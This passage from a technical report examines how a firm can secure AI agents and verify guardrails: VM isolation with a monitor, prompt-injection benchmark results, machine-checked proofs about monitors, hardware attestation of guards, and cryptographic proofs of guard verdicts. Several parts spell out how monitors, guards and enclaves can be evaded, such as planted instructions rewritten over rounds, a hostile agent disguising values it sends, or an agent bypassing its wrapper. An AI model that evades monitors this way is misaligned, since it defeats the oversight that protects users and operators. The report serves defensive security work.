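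The guarantees depend on the virtual machine's isolation, the monitor and the host, and *Kairos* doesn't cover escapes from the virtual machine. The trusted base therefore still includes the firm's own kernel. It also gains a hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), the programs that share the folder and a proxy that decrypts the agent's web traffic. The base may end up with more lines of code, but it becomes harder to attack because hostile code can reach a few virtual devices instead of the kernel's whole interface.

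The boundary adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request. These delays are negligible next to the time a model takes to answer, but 100,000 sequential file operations in the project folder would add about three minutes to a test run. The oracle's model calls add 17.7% more tokens on ordinary tasks.

On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of planted instructions, the monitor lowered attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, against 82.7% without the monitor. When the experimenters refused everything the policy couldn't approve, attack success hardly changed but completion fell to 42.7%. The policy provides nearly all the security, and deferral keeps completion high. Deferral helps less on open-ended tasks, where agents under attack finished 37.1% with the monitor and 55.5% without it. On another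 benchmark, an attacker who rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

None of these figures tests the boundary itself. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the experimenters replaced the virtual machine with an adapter. They ran each configuration once. The policy assumes that the agent doesn't disguise the values it sends. A hostile agent might disguise them, which would leave only the three guarantees.

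### What a proof about a monitor covers

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove which monitors stop planted instructions from leaking secrets. Defining a leak is the hard part, because some assistants disclose private data by design. A ban on all disclosure would rule out an AI assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free hours.

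Dongol's solution is to compare the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by watching the agent. The agent is relatively secure if

leaks of the agent ⊆ leaks of the reference agent

The meeting assistant passes because an attacker could have learned the free hours by sending a genuine request. It would fail if a planted instruction made it add a password reset code, which the reference agent never sends.

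The central theorem is about a fence, a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could make the agent call, and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys such instructions, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

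Small changes can reverse the result. If a fence comes after an untrusted email but before the agent reads a secret, the agent can still leak whatever was already in its memory. If a person approves use of a "send" tool, a planted message can use up the approval first. If the person instead approves the exact message, nothing else can go out, although an attacker who sees timing may still learn something. Dongol proves such verdicts for 25 small example agents.

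The proofs are about 31,600 lines long, and AI models working in Claude Code helped write them. Isabelle checked every step, so nobody has to trust those models. People still had to check that the definitions mean what the paper claims.

A running system gets the benefit of the theorems only if it meets seven assumptions:

| The proof assumes that | A running system breaks this if, for example, |
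|---|---|
| A trusted interpreter runs the plan | The model can skip or change a step |
| The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent has an unmonitored browser |
| Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | A program loads a project's notes at start-up |
| Refusals are invisible to the attacker | An error message or public log reveals them |
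| The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | The agent carries memory from one session to the next |
| The attacker can't write to trusted sources | The calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Dongol's theorems also concern a mathematical monitor, and no proof connects it to the code of a real one, whereas seL4's proof does cover its kernel's code. The theorems don't apply to the firm's agent, because they require a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the agent's main model chooses each command as it goes. They also cover leaks but not stray writes, so they can't support claim B. A monitor that refuses everything would satisfy the theorems too, so somebody has to measure separately whether the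 agent still gets its work done. The firm can still use the results as design rules, such as approving exact commands and restoring withdrawn tools only in a fresh session.

Amazon's cloud company AWS has gone further with production code. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the company's hypervisor that alone controls access to each virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices, so the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. AWS proved that the component keeps virtual machines' data private and unaltered, matches its specification and is free of memory errors. The proof assumes a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, and so far it covers only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine.

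The component became generally available in June 2026 and runs only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 chip. InfoQ (2026) calls the machines that have it the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. If the firm gave each agent its own virtual machine on this hardware, it would have much better grounds for trusting the isolation between agents. The programs that carry project files in and out would still not be formally verified.

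### How hardware can sign for a guard

Claim A has a different problem, because a guard can't block anything on a server where it isn't running. A person who uses somebody else's agent sees only its answers, so they have to trust the developer's description of the guard.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a trusted execution environment, an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operators and operating system. They built theirs with AWS's version, Nitro Enclaves, and the agent OpenClaw. It works as follows:

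1. **The developer publishes the guard** together with a wrapper, a program that passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers through the guard.
2. **The platform measures the wrapper.** When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash m of everything in it.
3. **The wrapper loads the developer's agent.** The agent stays secret, and m doesn't cover it.
4. **The agent answers under guard.** For an input x and an answer r, the wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r).
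5. **The platform signs** a document that contains m and d.
6. **The user checks the document.** The signature must lead back to the platform's published certificate, m must match the hash that the user computes from the published code, and d must match the input and the answer.

If all of this matches, the published wrapper ran on the platform and produced this answer to this input. In tests, the check caught all ten changes to the guard's code and all 200 changes to signed documents or answers.

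Guarding and answering took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server, and each signature added about a tenth of a second. The enclave server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8, because the enclave must keep its whole software stack in memory. The relative increase would be much smaller for a firm that already rents large servers.

### What the signature leaves open

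A valid signature doesn't show that the guard works well. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts. At that rate, 460 of the firm's 1,000 forbidden requests would pass, each with a valid signature. A dishonest developer can also privately test requests against the published guard until one gets through.

The wrapper called the guard and the main model as services outside the enclave, so m covers the code that makes the call but not the weights that produce the verdict. The guard's provider could replace those weights without changing m. To support claim A, the firm would have to run the guard inside the enclave, or in another enclave that the wrapper checks.

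Another gap is that the secret agent may be able to get around the wrapper if it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave. One suggested remedy is to limit the secret part to text such as prompts.

A genuine signature can also accompany something it doesn't cover. In the version that lets the agent request a signature during a chat, the hash leaves out the user's question, so a signed "yes" could accompany a different question. The demonstration agent's short summary for its user also quoted only the measurement of the applications. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate measurements for the whole image and the kernel, which a user also needs. An enclave in debug mode still produces a document, but its measurements are all zeros, so checking the signature alone is not enough.

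### What trusted hardware adds to the base

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) and *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) describe how the main platforms differ. Each adds firmware or low-level software and a company whose certificates the user must accept:

| Platform | Added firmware or low-level software | Certificates |
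|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The Nitro hypervisor, which signs the document | AWS |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware of a security processor on the chip, which signs locally | AMD |
| Intel TDX | A module that manages protected virtual machines, and an older kind of enclave that helps with signing | Intel |

The enclave's contents are also part of the trusted base. In the OpenClaw version they include a Linux kernel, Node.js, Python, system libraries, network proxies and a start-up script. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits advises builders to check the kernel, its start-up settings and several prebuilt programs that come with the tools. A measurement shows that these parts haven't changed since somebody approved them, but not that they were sound.

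Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware's security. In 2025, two teams defeated both the secrecy and the signatures it provides with equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). A later attack that year worked on newer memory and against the protections of all three big chipmakers, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports. These attacks need physical access to the server, which the chipmakers' threat models exclude. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind the signing keys on an older generation of AMD server chips using only software.

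The physical attacks matter more when the developer owns the server than when they rent an enclave from AWS, because a developer who rents can't physically access the machine's memory. The user wanted the signature to guard against a dishonest developer, and one who owns the server can carry out these attacks.

Mistakes in using the hardware may be the greater risk. Meta uses AI models to process some WhatsApp messages on protected AMD and Nvidia hardware, so that Meta itself can't read the messages. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, including eight high-severity ones. One was that nothing guaranteed the signed documents were fresh. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says the eight high-severity issues could have let attackers bypass the service's privacy guarantees,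 and describes fixes. A separate review by NCC Group (2025) had to cover the prompts, the models that guard the output, the start-up program and the graphics chips' settings.

### Giving the key only to the right guard

The firm can use attestation to enforce the guard instead of producing a signed document for every answer, which its programmers would have little reason to check. AWS lets a key service decrypt a secret only for an enclave with approved measurements. The firm could encrypt its access key for the main model this way, so that only a gateway with the approved guard can reach the model.

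This would have caught several of the failures that affect claim A, including a forgotten server and an unapproved release. It works only if no other copy of the access key exists. It also misses any switch the gateway reads after starting, because changing the switch doesn't change the measurement. Every setting that can turn off the guard therefore has to be in the measured image, along with the expected hash of the guard's weights.

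### Proving the arithmetic itself

A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone check that a particular model produced a particular score, without trusting the machine that ran the model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward models, which score other models' answers. A guard's verdict is also a score, so the method could in principle cover guards.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each request, it runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, records every operation and builds a proof. An auditor can check the proof without having the full set of weights or rerunning the model.

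Checking is cheap because of a fact about polynomials. Most of the work in a model consists of multiplying matrices. The proof system rewrites the claim that C = AB as an equation between polynomials. If the claimed product is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, which can agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes the error. For polynomials of degree at most δ in one variable, over a number system with |F| elements, a false claim survives one check with probability at most

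δ ÷ |F|

Here δ is at most 3 and |F| is about 2²⁵⁴. Over a whole model, Liao and colleagues put this part of the error below 2⁻²²⁰. The system's security also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

On a 192-core server with a powerful graphics chip, building a proof took from 49.8 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model and a short text to 206.1 seconds for an eight-billion-parameter model and a longer text. Tying the calculation to the committed weights took three quarters of the longer time. Checking a proof took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds.

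At 206 seconds each, proofs for the firm's 100,000 monthly requests would keep eight such servers busy all month, and the firm's guard may be larger than any model in the test. Checking a random sample is more practical. Suppose the firm rents its guard, and the provider must commit to every verdict before learning which 1,000 requests it has to prove. Those proofs would take about 57 hours on one server. If the provider skipped the guard on 1% of requests, its chance of escaping detection would be less than one in 20,000. However, the check comes too late to stop the requests that got through, and the researchers recommend the method for later audits.

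The whole-number arithmetic also changes some results. In the researchers' tests, the proved model and the ordinary one ranked pairs of answers differently in 1% to 6.5% of cases, depending on the model and the length of the text. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the firm would have to measure that version's miss rate. If 1% of the guard's 960 monthly blocks became passes, its misses would rise from 40 to about 50, the most that claim A allows.

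The proof starts after the tokenizer has split the text and the model has looked up each token's embedding. If a program drops the last paragraph of a request before that point, the provider can still prove that the verdict on the rest was computed correctly.

What a proof covers matters as much as whether it is valid. In a test on two small models, researchers swapped the request's identity, the model, the settings or one of three other details, and an ordinary inference proof remained valid each time. That proof has the same weakness as a signature that leaves out the question. The researchers' own system rejected all six swaps because its proofs include those details.

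### The firm's base before and after

Before any of these changes, both claims depend on the operating system, hardware, compilers, release pipeline, and administrators. Claim A also depends on the guard's weights, its policy text, and the software that runs the guard and supplies its input. Claim B also depends on the program that starts the sandbox and on the list of writable folders.

| Change | Parts removed | Parts added | Work lost |
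|---|---|---|---|
| Claim B: virtual machine with a monitor at its edge | The old sandbox and its start program; the list of writable folders shrinks to one shared folder | Hypervisor, folder-sharing programs, monitor, network proxy | About 1.9 ms per file operation; more if effects have to wait for a decision |
| Claim B: proved isolation between virtual machines | Most of the cloud hypervisor, for the calls that the proof covers | The specification and the proof checker | No published slowdown; only Graviton5 machines qualify |
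| Claim A: access key for the attested guard only | Host operating system, and administrators who can't approve a measurement | Platform firmware and signing keys, enclave image, key service and its rules | Answers 25–38% slower in the OpenClaw test; a larger server |
| Claim A: cryptographic proof of each verdict | Inference engine, model compiler, chips and staff of whoever runs the guard | Proof checker, its public parameters, whole-number version of the guard | 50–206 seconds per proof, plus changed verdicts |

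Each row describes a separate change and assumes that the firm has set up the new parts correctly. The fence has no row because it supports neither claim.

### Whether this only moves trust

Cesarano and Monperrus object that signed build records only shift trust to the signer. The same objection applies to attestation, since users who no longer have to trust the developer have to trust AWS, AMD or Intel instead.

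The objection is weaker for cryptographic proofs and machine-checked mathematics. A provider can run the guard on faulty chips with a buggy engine, and the worst outcome is a proof that fails the check. It also doesn't matter which AI model wrote Dongol's proofs. In both cases, trust in a small checker replaces trust in a large producer, as in the 1992 design by Lampson and colleagues. Some trust remains. For instance, if someone created the proof system's public parameters from a secret number, users must trust that person to have discarded it, since anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

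Where trust does move, the firm can check whether what it now relies on is less likely to fail than what it relied on before. Suppose that in 2% of months an administrator's mistake leaves some server without the approved guard. If the attested gateway and its key rules fail in 0.5% of months, the change cuts that term of the sum bound by three quarters. If the firm is new to enclaves and its setup has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the change makes matters worse. The eight high-severity findings at Meta suggest this is a realistic worry.

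The effect of attestation on the trusted base also depends on whether the new party was already in it. A firm that rents its servers from AWS depends on AWS's hypervisor and hardware with or without enclaves, so attestation adds few new parts. For a firm with its own servers, attestation adds a chipmaker's signing system, and the firm's staff still control the physical machines.

For claim B, the virtual machine is the best place to start because it protects the firm's kernel from hostile code with little overhead. For claim A, a firm that already uses AWS should first restrict the access key. It needs cryptographic proofs only if it rents its guard from a provider it has reason to doubt. None of these measures makes the guard more accurate, so the 40 forbidden requests it misses each month will still get through.
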